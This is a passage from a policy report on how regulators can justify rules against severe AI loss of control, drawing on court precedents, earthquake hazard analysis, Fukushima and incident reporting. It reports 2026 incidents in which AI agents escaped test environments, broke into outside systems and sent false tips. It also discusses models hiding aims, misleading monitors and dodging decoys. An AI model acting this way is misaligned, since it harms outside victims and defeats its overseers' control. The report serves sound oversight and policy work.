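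The Council relied on the *precautionary principle*, which lets authorities act against a serious danger before scientists have established that it is real. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) explains that the judges did not require conclusive evidence of the risk or of how bad the harm would be, but ruled out measures based on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Regulators must first carry out as thorough a scientific assessment as the data and the available time allow.

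The EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk from virginiamycin in Denmark, which had already banned the drug in feed, and wanted measurements of how much resistance spread from livestock. The court let the Council overrule the committee because deciding how much risk society should accept is a political decision, but the Council had to explain its disagreement at a scientific level at least equal to the committee's. Regulators also may not aim for "zero risk", according to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals* (2002).

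A regulator could cite the break-ins of 2026 to show that a rule on AI agents that attack outside systems rests on much more than conjecture. A rule aimed only at systems with hidden goals would be easier to challenge, because no developer has disclosed such a case, and it would need at least good laboratory evidence. If an expert panel thought the risk acceptable, a regulator that disagreed would have to answer the panel's reasoning in detail.

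A companion case, brought by the drug company Alpharma, would help a regulator deal with developers that have reported no incidents. The Council had banned another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without consulting the committee about it, and the court accepted evidence from related antibiotics instead. A regulator could likewise rely on incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic when writing rules for a company with similar agents.

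The same court was stricter when regulators changed their minds without new evidence. In its *Judgment of the Court of First Instance in Joined Cases T-74/00* and others, it annulled European Commission decisions on appetite-suppressing drugs because neither the scientific data nor the Commission's view of acceptable risk had changed since its 1996 decision. A regulator that tightens an AI limit should therefore identify what it has learned or explain why it now accepts less risk.

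### The United States: danger and significant risk

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. When the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline, manufacturers demanded proof of actual harm. Proof was hard to get because people also absorb lead from food, paint and dust, and researchers could not find an unexposed group for comparison.

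In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), a federal appeals court voted five to four to uphold the EPA's limits on lead in gasoline. The majority reasoned that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, so a less likely harm can justify a rule if it is more severe. The EPA could draw conclusions from imperfect data and unconfirmed theories, but not from "hunches or wild guesses". It could also consider lead from gasoline as part of people's total exposure, even if the amount from gasoline would have been harmless alone.

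Under this test, a regulator would not have to wait for a billion-dollar AI failure. It could use a logic tree if it gave reasons for the weights, and it could act on the combined risk from ten developers even if each one's share was small. But another section of the Clean Air Act applied only to pollutants with an actual "adverse effect" on health, and an AI law with that wording would force the regulator to wait for harm.

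The Supreme Court required more justification in the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its policy was to presume that a cancer-causing chemical had no safe level and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. An industry witness calculated that existing exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected the estimate and replied that nobody could calculate the benefits of the lower limit precisely.

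The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that OSHA first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a significant risk at the old limit. He added that this requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket", and that OSHA could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of water was clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might want to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor. Only three of the nine justices signed that part of the opinion. Justice Powell wrote separately that an agency could rely on expert opinion when nobody could quantify a risk, but that the costs must not be wholly disproportionate to the benefits.

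Stevens's "more likely than not" test could be a problem for an AI regulator. Suppose the regulator considers any annual frequency above 1 in 10,000 significant. In the worked tree, the branches above that level have 49 percent of the weight, so a developer's lawyer could argue that the regulator has missed the standard by a little over one percentage point. The regulator should answer that the risk is the mean frequency, 0.0026 a year, which already allows for the chance that the pessimistic branches are wrong. *Ethyl* supports this answer because the court treated probability as part of the danger, not as doubt about whether a danger exists. The Benzene opinion does not settle the matter, so the regulator should state that its finding is about the mean and explain why.

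A poor justification can delay a sound rule for years. In 1987, OSHA readopted its limit of 1 part per million, this time with numerical estimates of the risk.

### Predictions nobody can check

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to make the optimistic assumption that permanently buried nuclear waste would never leak. In *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld that assumption, although it might take thousands of years to find out whether it was right.

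The NRC had acknowledged that it could be wrong if water entered the storage site after an earthquake, a meteor strike or human digging. It had also deliberately overestimated the radioactive gas that would escape before the site was sealed, to compensate for possible optimism about what would happen later. The justices held that courts must generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field at the frontiers of science.

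This rule would help an AI regulator that published its whole logic tree, including the branches that contradicted its conclusion. It would also help a regulator that decided severe loss of control was too unlikely to regulate. The deference protects careful predictions, whether cautious or optimistic, but does not make them accurate.

Recent Supreme Court decisions differ in how closely they review agencies' choices. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) reports that the Court has extended substantial deference to nearly every choice agencies make in environmental reviews. But Jacobi and Mickel (2025), in *Skidmore in Post-Loper Bright Env't Law*, describe the Court's review in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) as unprecedented. The Court blocked a plan to reduce air pollution that crosses state lines because the EPA had not adequately explained whether its limits still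 made sense if some states dropped out. An AI regulator that calculates a limit on the assumption that ten developers will comply should therefore explain what happens if a court exempts four of them.

### What Loper Bright changed

For 40 years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even if the judges read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, though they may still find the agency's reading persuasive.

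Suppose Congress told an agency to prevent "catastrophic AI failures" without defining the term. A judge would decide whether a $1 billion loss of data qualifies. The agency would estimate the probability of such a loss, because courts must still defer to agencies on fact-finding and policy. If Congress expressly let the agency define the term, the court would check only that the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned properly.

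The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* suggests that agencies may lose more cases about what laws mean, but also gives reasons the losses could be limited. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) lists questions that *Loper Bright* left open, including how much weight judges should give an agency's reading of a law.

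A court would probably decide *Ethyl* the same way today. The judges deferred heavily to the EPA's reading of "endanger", which a court could not do after *Loper Bright*, but they also concluded that the reading was correct. *Loper Bright* also left earlier holdings in place.

The greater obstacle to an American rule on loss of control is legal authority. In the Benzene case, Stevens refused to assume, without a clear mandate from Congress, that OSHA had sweeping power over industry. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear congressional authorization for rules of great economic and political significance. A regulator that stretched an old consumer-protection law to cover severe loss of control could lose in court no matter how good its hazard curve was. The regulator needs a law that names the danger, permits action before anyone is harmed, and specifies who sets the target.

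### Whether the probabilities mean anything

A rule can survive in court and still be a bad idea. In their well-known 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on estimates like those in the worked tree. The essay is about human extinction, but much of its reasoning applies to any AI failure that nobody has seen.

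Critics first object that AI catastrophes have no *reference class*, a set of similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of millions of other drivers, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. A regulator can partly answer this objection by dividing the event into steps. The incidents of 2026 strengthened that answer by providing real examples of the first step, an agent's break-in, but there is still no reference class for the step from a break-in to $1 billion of damage.

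Narayanan and Kapoor's next premise is that no tested theory can replace the missing records. They are right, and nothing that happened in 2026 changed this. AI analysts still have no equivalent of the Gutenberg–Richter law.

That leaves expert judgment, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters cannot demonstrate skill at predicting very rare events. If an event has a 0.1 percent chance of happening and a forecaster puts it at 1 percent, this tenfold mistake worsens the expected score by only about 0.00008 under a common scoring rule that averages the squared errors. For comparison, answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. It would take hundreds of such questions to expose the mistake. Seed questions about near-term events don't solve this problem, and neither did the 2026 incidents.

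Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. But a regulator that rejects a precaution also relies on a probability, even if it doesn't state one. If a safeguard costs $5 million a year and its only benefit would be to prevent a $1 billion loss, rejecting it on cost grounds makes sense only if the loss would happen less than once in 200 years.

The remaining disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to act. They favor policies that make sense under a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, but they oppose restrictions on AI development. Their objection is strong against expensive restrictions, because the worked tree's mean depends mostly on a value that nobody has measured. But a regulator could accept all their premises and still impose cheap requirements.

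### Waiting for better evidence

Other critics accept that AI may be dangerous but want stronger evidence before governments act. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, partly because he thought it was not based on empirical analysis of AI systems. He also wrote that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed another AI safety bill, SB 53.

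The case for waiting rests partly on the premise that early rules often target the wrong danger. The International AI Safety Report accepts this as half of what it calls the *evidence dilemma*. Governments may impose useless rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. The dilemma shows that waiting has risks too, though not that acting early is right.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell dispute another assumption made by people who want to wait, that evidence will accumulate without rules. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they argue that demanding too much evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and they note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They want the first AI rules to produce evidence, for example through incident reports, outside risk assessments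 and protection for whistleblowers.

The events of 2026 support requiring AI developers to search for incidents and report them. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and found break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed. Such a rule might have uncovered these cases earlier. The need for evidence justifies rules on reporting and testing, but it does not justify an expensive limit on how often severe failures may happen.

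Scientists may also be slow to agree. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus on advanced AI to the speed of technological change. If a regulator waited for specialists to agree about one generation of models, developers might replace those models first.

The hardest premise to assess is that warnings will come before a disaster. In the 2026 incidents, small failures did come first, they did limited damage, and companies responded. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that automatically blocks actions that look like attempts to escape a test environment. Someone who favors waiting could reasonably say this is how learning from small accidents should work. But OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the July break-in and let the testing continue. The incidents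 also don't show whether a system that hid its aims would give any warning.

The companies' position has changed too. The bar association reports that in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would welcome safety requirements for developers of the most advanced AI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said development needed to slow down. These statements weaken the objection that the industry considers any such rule unworkable. They do not show that a particular rule is good, since large companies can afford requirements that would drive out smaller competitors.

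### The risks of regulating

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including regulation. A strict limit on tests of AI hacking skills might prevent an escape, but it might also leave a security flaw undiscovered until criminals find it. A principle that forbids every risky choice would forbid both the tests and the limit.

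This is a good objection to a rule that demands proof of safety whatever the cost. It is much weaker against the principle as the court applied it in *Pfizer*, which requires a scientific assessment and a proportionate response. Sunstein himself supports a narrower principle for catastrophic risks.

It is harder to decide how much the requirement should be allowed to cost. Meeting the target in the worked tree prevents an expected loss of about $2.5 million a year for each developer. If the requirement also delayed medicines or security tools worth $10 million a year, it would do more harm than good. In a 2024 article, the legal scholar Noam Kolt proposed that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give extra weight to the worst outcomes. A regulator that counted each dollar of catastrophic loss as five would value the benefit at $12.5 million, which exceeds the $10 million cost, so the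 requirement would pass.

The choice of weight can therefore decide whether the rule passes, and it cannot be determined by a hazard study. The regulator should publish the weight and treat it as the rule's safety margin. The incidents of 2026 showed that developers will bear large costs after a scare, but they did little to settle this part of the dispute because nobody has measured the benefits people lost because of the pauses.

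In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies often do better by becoming good at recovery than by trying to prevent dangers they cannot predict. For this reason, any AI requirement should include backups, spare capacity and practiced emergency plans. But these measures work best against failures that people can eventually stop, and they cannot replace prevention if an AI system keeps doing damage while people try to recover.

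### Cheap, reversible or useful anyway

A regulator can avoid much of the argument about probabilities by starting with requirements that would be worthwhile even if severe loss of control were impossible. For example, isolated test networks also keep out ordinary hackers, and activity logs help staff find bugs. These benefits are easier to demonstrate than making an event that has never happened less frequent.

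A mistaken rule does less harm if it can be reversed. The Council described its antibiotic ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research. The EPA reduced lead in gasoline in steps over five years instead of banning it, and the D.C. Circuit noted this in the rule's favor in *Ethyl*. An AI rule could similarly begin with the most powerful agents and expire after two years unless the regulator renewed it.

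Critics can fairly reply that temporary rules tend to become permanent and that many cheap rules together can be expensive. A rule may also be cheap only for some companies. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the benzene limit would cost about $1,390 per protected worker in rubber manufacturing and $82,000 in part of the oil refining industry. The regulator should therefore estimate the cost to a small AI developer separately from the cost to a company like OpenAI.

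Cheap measures may also leave the risk too high. The regulator then has to defend a more expensive requirement and will need the frequency estimate after all. The justification should be stronger for requirements that cost more.

### A template for the written justification

The following example justifies requiring developers to test their agents' hacking skills on networks with no physical route to the internet. The range comes from the worked tree and, like the costs, is invented.

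| Part | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Every step from the cause to the damage, marking any step without a precedent | An agent that cannot solve its task breaks into a software company, and harmful code spreads to thousands of customers before anyone stops it. No AI agent has yet caused damage on that scale. |
| Evidence | Incidents, tests and comparable failures, including evidence against the rule | Agents from several developers broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. None of the disclosed damage came near $1 billion. |
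| Range | The mean, median and high percentiles, and the reasons for the extremes | The mean is 0.0026 a year, the median 0.00002 and the 95th percentile 0.02. Most of the mean comes from one pessimistic branch. |
| Alternatives considered | Other measures, including no rule, and why the regulator rejected them | Monitoring alone could fail if the agent's reasoning also misleads the monitor. Banning the tests would leave developers ignorant of what their models can do. |
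| Cost | Money, delay and lost benefits, for large and small developers | Equipment and slower testing cost a large developer $500,000 a year and a small one $100,000. |
| Date of review | A fixed date, and events that would bring it forward | The regulator will review the rule in 12 months, or sooner after a serious incident or a major new model. |

The entries should be specific enough for an opponent to check them against one another. For example, if each event costs $1 billion, the rule pays for itself at a large developer if it lowers the annual frequency by 0.0005, about a fifth of the mean. A critic who thinks tests cause much less than a fifth of the risk can then dispute that figure instead of arguing about precaution in general.

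### Boards, auditors and judges

A developer and a regulator could both use this template, but they have to prove different things. A developer must persuade its board or an outside auditor that its system is safe enough. The auditor can read confidential logs, repeat tests and reject the argument if the evidence is weak. Uncertainty counts against the developer, because it chose to build the system and knows the most about it.

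Directors also have legal duties. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to monitor a central safety risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let such a suit proceed against the directors of an ice cream company after its contaminated products killed three people. The board of an AI developer should therefore at least receive regular reports of incidents and know who can stop a test. But a board's approval is not enough to protect the public. As Kolt points out, AI companies do not bear the full cost of the harm they cause, so a risk that is acceptable to shareholders may be unacceptable to everyone else.

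To defend a rule in court, a regulator must show that the law allows it, that the regulator considered the relevant evidence, and that its conclusion follows from that evidence. It does not have to convince a judge that AI systems are dangerous or that its estimate is correct. Uncertainty is less of a problem for a regulator in court than for a developer facing an auditor, provided the regulator discloses it.

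Lawmakers can shift the burden of proof to companies. Stevens noted that Congress had made companies prove the safety of some toxic substances, but not in OSHA's law. If an AI law required developers to prove that their agents were safe before releasing them, the regulator could refuse permission because the evidence was inadequate, without first proving a significant risk.

American courts generally judge a rule by the reasons and evidence the agency relied on when it adopted the rule, not by a better explanation written after the lawsuit begins. This is a problem when the best evidence is in a developer's confidential logs. The regulator should publish a summary that critics can answer and put the full logs in the sealed part of its record, where the judges can read them.

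## Testing the estimate and deciding when to revise it

If a regulator waits for a severe loss of control before checking its estimate, it will learn too late whether the estimate was right. Seismologists have the same problem with shaking expected once in 10,000 years. Some of them test their estimates by looking for fragile objects that are still intact but that such shaking would have destroyed.

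### Rocks that never fell

In parts of California, boulders stand on narrow bases and would topple in a strong earthquake. If a boulder has stood that way for thousands of years, the site has probably not shaken hard enough to topple it in that time. If shaking that strong came more often than about once in 7,000 years, a boulder would have less than a 5 percent chance of standing for 21,000 years.

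In *Earthquake Hazard Uncertainties Improved Using Precariously Balanced Rocks*, Rood, Rood and colleagues (2020) applied this reasoning near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in central California. They built 3D models of seven boulders and calculated how likely each was to topple at different levels of shaking. They dated the boulders by measuring beryllium-10, an isotope that cosmic rays produce in exposed rock, and found that neighboring blocks had fallen away about 21,000 years ago, leaving the boulders in their present shape.

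The team then took the logic tree from the plant's hazard study, with an updated ground-motion model. They set the weight to zero on every end branch that gave the most fragile boulder less than a 5 percent chance of surviving, and scaled up the other weights. The mean estimate of the shaking expected once in 10,000 years fell by 27 percent, from 1.02 g to 0.74 g. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile narrowed by 49 percent, from 0.47–1.51 g to 0.44–0.97 g. By a rough calculation, about 93 percent of the original weight was on branches inconsistent with the boulder's survival, although the plant's study had followed the SSHAC process at Level 3.

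The size of the correction is uncertain, since the mean fell by as little as 8 percent or as much as 51 percent under other assumptions about the boulder's age and stability. The cutoff is also abrupt, because a branch that gives the boulder a 4 percent chance of surviving loses all the weight it would keep at 6 percent. Bayesian updating would be smoother, but Rood and colleagues left it for later work. According to Imperial College London's *Earthquake forecasting clues unearthed in strange precariously balanced rocks*, the funders included Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns the plant and employed three of the authors. Global Earthquake Model's *'Rock recorders' reveal drastic drop in earthquake hazard forecasts for Los Angeles* describes a similar result near the San Andreas fault.

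AI agents don't have thousands of years of history to study, but a regulator could make up for this by monitoring many decoys at once. Suppose companies leave 3,000 decoy passwords in places where agents work, and no agent uses one in a year. By the rule of three, we could then be 95% confident that the rate of misuse is below about one per 1,000 decoy-years. This would test the early steps toward a disaster but not the last one, and a model that recognized the decoys might leave them alone.

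A boulder that is still standing shows that shaking strong enough to topple it has not happened while it has stood there, so it can only lower a hazard estimate. Evidence that could raise an estimate has to come from traces of past events, such as the sand that a tsunami leaves inland.

### The wave at Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's Tohoku region. Japan's 2005 hazard map had put the maximum magnitude off Fukushima and neighboring Miyagi at 7.7 to 8.0, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). A magnitude 9 earthquake releases about 32 times as much energy as a magnitude 8. The mapmakers had divided the region into zones and had not considered a rupture that crossed from one to another. They also relied on an older magnitude scale that levels off at around 8, so it could understate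 the size of the largest earthquakes. After the 2004 Sumatra earthquake, some seismologists had suggested that magnitude 9 was possible wherever one tectonic plate slides beneath another, but Japan's disaster planners do not appear to have taken this into account.

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood on the coast, with the ground around its first four reactors 10 meters above the local reference sea level. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), revised its estimate of the largest tsunami several times:

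| Date | Basis | Height in meters |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The tsunami from Chile's 1960 earthquake | 3.1 |
| 2002 | A new method from Japan's civil engineering society | 5.7 |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake nearby | Up to 10.2 at the coast and 15.7 on land |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a repeat of a tsunami in the year 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 |
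| 2011 | The tsunami itself | About 13 at the plant, with flooding up to 15.5 |

TEPCO raised some of its seawater pumps after the 2002 and 2009 estimates, but did nothing to protect the plant from the much higher waves in the 2008 calculations. Its staff later explained that nobody had recorded a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, that government agencies did not expect one there, and that the source of the 869 tsunami was still unknown. The company asked for a review of the methods, and that review was due to produce a new method in 2013.

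The older tsunami was well documented. In *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) point out that a 1974 catalog listed it as one of the region's most severe and cited 19 studies of it. TEPCO's own surveyors had found sand from it north of the plant. The company reported its revised estimates to Japan's nuclear regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before the wave arrived. The flood disabled 12 of the plant's 13 emergency generators, and three reactor cores melted.

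The Onagawa plant, owned by a different company and closer to the earthquake, survived a wave of about the same height. In 1968, its planners had also estimated a likely maximum of about 3 meters, but they put the plant at 14.8 meters because they knew of the tsunamis of 869 and 1611. The ground there sank by a meter during the earthquake, so the plant stayed above the water by less than a meter. In the 1960s, TEPCO had instead cut a bluff about 30 meters high down to 10 meters, partly to make it easier to bring in equipment and pump seawater.

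TEPCO could have acted on the 2008 figures without believing them, by moving generators and batteries uphill or sealing doorways while the research continued. The figures came from hypothetical earthquakes, but a 2001 study had suggested that giant tsunamis struck that coast every 800 to 1,100 years. If assessors had given only a 10 percent weight to a wave far above the plant's defenses once in 1,000 years, that possibility alone would have added 1 in 10,000 to the mean annual frequency. By waiting for the review, TEPCO in effect gave it a weight of zero. The National Research Council accepts that better defenses might still not have been enough.

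### Whether the maps had failed

The earthquake revived an old argument about hazard maps. In *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, Stein, Geller and Liu (2012) pointed out that destructive earthquakes in China in 2008, Haiti in 2010 and Japan in 2011 had struck areas that maps showed as relatively safe. They argued that earthquake records are nearly always too short to reveal the pattern of large earthquakes, so mapmakers fill the gaps with their preconceptions. They wanted mapmakers to publish their maps' uncertainties and test each map against a simple alternative, such as one that spreads the hazard evenly across a region.

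The seismologists Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) had already answered an earlier version of this criticism, which called for abandoning the method altogether. In *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, they argued that the critics had confused the occurrence of earthquakes with calculations of shaking. A map typically shows the level of shaking that each site has a 10 percent chance of exceeding in 50 years. If the map is right, shaking should exceed the mapped level at about a tenth of sites in that time, so one strong earthquake in a quiet area does not refute it.

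This is a good defense of the calculation, but not of its inputs. Japan's map was wrong about the largest possible earthquake, and a correct formula could not fix that. The defense also makes a map harder to test. If no single event can count against the map, its makers must say what would. Even a count of exceedances takes decades to become informative, because one earthquake shakes many neighboring sites at once.

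Warner Marzocchi and Thomas Jordan proposed a way to do this in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems* (2014). Before looking at the results, analysts choose a set of observations that they consider interchangeable, such as whether shaking at a site passes a moderate level in each of 50 years. Suppose the branches put the yearly chance between 5 and 15 percent. If the shaking passes that level in 15 of the 50 years, a count at least that high has only about a 1 in 200 chance even on the highest branch, so the tree probably has an ontological error, meaning that none of its branches is right. Adjusting their weights would not fix this, so the analysts need a new model.

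The test requires the observations to be interchangeable. Fifty years of ground shaking at one site may meet this requirement, but incidents from three generations of AI models probably don't. A version of the test for AI would therefore have to use many observations of one generation over a few months.

In March 2012, before this argument was settled, the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, used its power to demand information from license holders and told every nuclear plant to re-evaluate its earthquake and flood hazards with current methods. If the new hazard exceeded what a plant was designed for, the owner had to analyze the consequences and report interim measures. Diablo Canyon's response included the hazard study that was later tested against the balanced rocks. An NRC task force had wanted plants to repeat the re-evaluation every ten years, but the agency chose to have its own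 staff watch for new information instead.

### Deciding in advance what would change the weights

TEPCO's reasons for waiting were all plausible, and a company or regulator can nearly always find a plausible reason to discount an unwelcome result. Assessors can guard against this by writing down which observations would move each weight, and by how much, before anyone has seen them. Jackson and colleagues note that Bayesian methods can update AI risk estimates with benchmark results, attack exercises and real incidents. For the worked tree, the list might look like this:

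| Branch | Evidence that would raise its weight | Evidence that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| A severe event is impossible | Staff stop the agents in all of 50 unannounced drills | An agent keeps operating for a day after staff try to stop it |
| Incidents become only ten times rarer per tenfold rise in damage | At least 3 of the next 40 incidents costing $1 million or more reach $10 million | None of the 40 does |
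| Safeguards weaken | 12 or more incidents costing at least $1 million in a year | 8 or fewer |
| A system hides its aims | A model secretly pursues one objective across unrelated tasks | Testers who reliably find aims that colleagues planted find none in the released model |

The thresholds for safeguards come from Bayes' rule. The tree predicts 4 such incidents a year if safeguards hold and 20 if they weaken. Ten incidents would be almost equally likely in either case, and each incident above or below ten changes the odds by a factor of five. Twelve incidents would raise the weight on "weaken" from 0.5 to 0.96 and the mean frequency from 0.0026 to 0.0043. Eight would lower the weight to 0.04 and the mean frequency to 0.001.

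Four incidents should not change anyone's mind that much. They do here because the tree includes only two rates, and a true rate of ten a year could easily produce either count. The calculation also treats incidents as independent, although a single faulty test setup can cause several. If the assessors worked through the thresholds in advance, they would see that they need a branch for a rate between the two, and they could add it before they had the count.

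The second row has a more practical problem. At four incidents a year, one developer would take ten years to reach 40. Ten similar developers could together reach that number in one year, but only if they reported their incidents to someone who combined them.

### Learning from near misses

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. Eighteen months later, the same sequence at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of the core. The operators there did not know about the Davis-Besse incident.

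The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor program has looked for such warnings since 1979. Plants must report certain failures, and analysts calculate the probability that each one would have led to core damage, taking the failure as given and assuming that every remaining safeguard has its usual chance of failing. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. There had been no catastrophic leak, but analysts in the program put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

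An analyst could do the same for AI. Suppose an agent escapes a test and publishes harmful code, and the developer's monitor misses it. The escape and the missed alarm have already happened, so the analyst needs to estimate only the remaining steps. If the public registry had a 1 in 20 chance of missing the code, its users a 1 in 10 chance of failing to contain it, and the damage then a 1 in 50 chance of reaching $1 billion, the incident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming severe. Twelve such incidents in a year would imply an annual frequency of about 0.0012. That is about half of the worked tree's mean, and calculating it does not require assuming a value for b.

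The 1 in 50 is still a guess, so the weakest step remains. But the method ties the guess to a particular incident, so specialists can argue about real systems and response times. Ranking incidents this way is also better than ranking them by damage, because a harmless escape that got past four of five safeguards deserves more attention than a damaging escape that got past only one.

Reactor analysts have a risk model of every American plant, and the plants' reports reach one agency in a common format. AI has no comparable models or reporting system. An AI program would need a shared model of the safeguards that keep a typical agent from causing a severe loss, complete logs, and a count of the agents running, so that analysts do not mistake growth in use for growth in danger. Those analysts should work for neither the developers nor their competitors. Above all, the program would need developers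 to report events that did no harm.

### What developers must report

In the United States, no general federal rule requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but that rule is meant to protect shareholders.

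State laws set a high threshold for mandatory reporting of AI incidents. California officials said that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance research group. Laws in New York and Illinois that take effect at the beginning of 2027 define reportable incidents in essentially the same way. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly qualified for mandatory reporting.

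OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. The office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, though it is unclear whether the AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident. Fischer and Presta also describe slow disclosures by companies that set their own timetable. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then sent an email to a general public inbox. It later apologized. Google took almost two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

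Some reporting delays begin before the company knows about the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that the company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened this delay only slightly. Regulators should record the time from the event to its discovery as well as the time from discovery to the report.

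GovAI's first recommendation is to extend mandatory reporting to near misses. It also wants the rules to cover training, testing and internal use, where most of the 2026 incidents began, and to require independent investigations of serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data and show that they had fixed what failed.

In October 2026, the US government took a partial step toward a precursor program. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the federal standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into acting. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control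 incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. These definitions would suit a precursor program well because they depend on which safeguards failed, not on the damage.

However, the practices are voluntary, and the agencies leave a common severity score for future work, so for now two developers could grade the same event differently. According to Hoefer, the document creates channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies, and a White House task force has separately started designing a way for developers to report to federal officials. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing among the areas that still need work. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI.

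Candid reporting is the hardest thing to require. As Hoefer observes, a report that helps other developers prevent an accident also gives plaintiffs evidence of what the company knew and when. GovAI suggests trying *safe harbors*, which would protect companies that report early. American aviation has had one since 1976. Pilots send reports of close calls to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and prompt reporting generally spares them a penalty for an unintentional violation. An AI safe harbor could protect the report while still letting victims sue over what the agent did.

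### When to reopen the estimate

The National Research Council drew one overarching lesson from Fukushima, that plant owners and regulators must actively look for new information about hazards and act on it in time. A regulator can build this into an AI requirement by naming the events that reopen the estimate and what happens while the assessors work. The deadlines below are only suggestions:

| Trigger | What happens immediately | Deadline for a revised estimate |
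|---|---|---|
| A new model generation | The old limits on access stay in place until the new model has taken the standard tests | 30 days after testing |
| A new class of incident | Every developer with similar agents checks its logs and restricts the access that made the incident possible | 60 days |
| A failed safeguard | The developer stops counting the safeguard toward its limit | Before the safeguard gets any credit again |
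| A count outside the range fixed in advance | The assessors update the weights by the agreed formula | 30 days |

For most new models, it should be enough to rerun a fixed set of tests and compare the results with the previous model's. The expert panel would meet only if a harmful behavior had become, say, three times as common, or if the developer planned to give the model tools that the estimate did not cover.

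A new class of incident requires more thought, because it may show that the tree is missing a branch. OpenAI's agents coordinating through a shared message board would have been one example, and the first case of a model hiding an aim from its developer would have been another. The assessors should decide whether any existing branch covered the event and record their decision. If no branch did, the tree has an ontological error and they should redraw it.

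A developer should respond fastest when a safeguard fails. In the earlier example, the developer needed two independent safeguards to meet its target. If one failed, the developer would miss that target immediately, whatever the investigation later found, so it should restrict its agents until it has a replacement.

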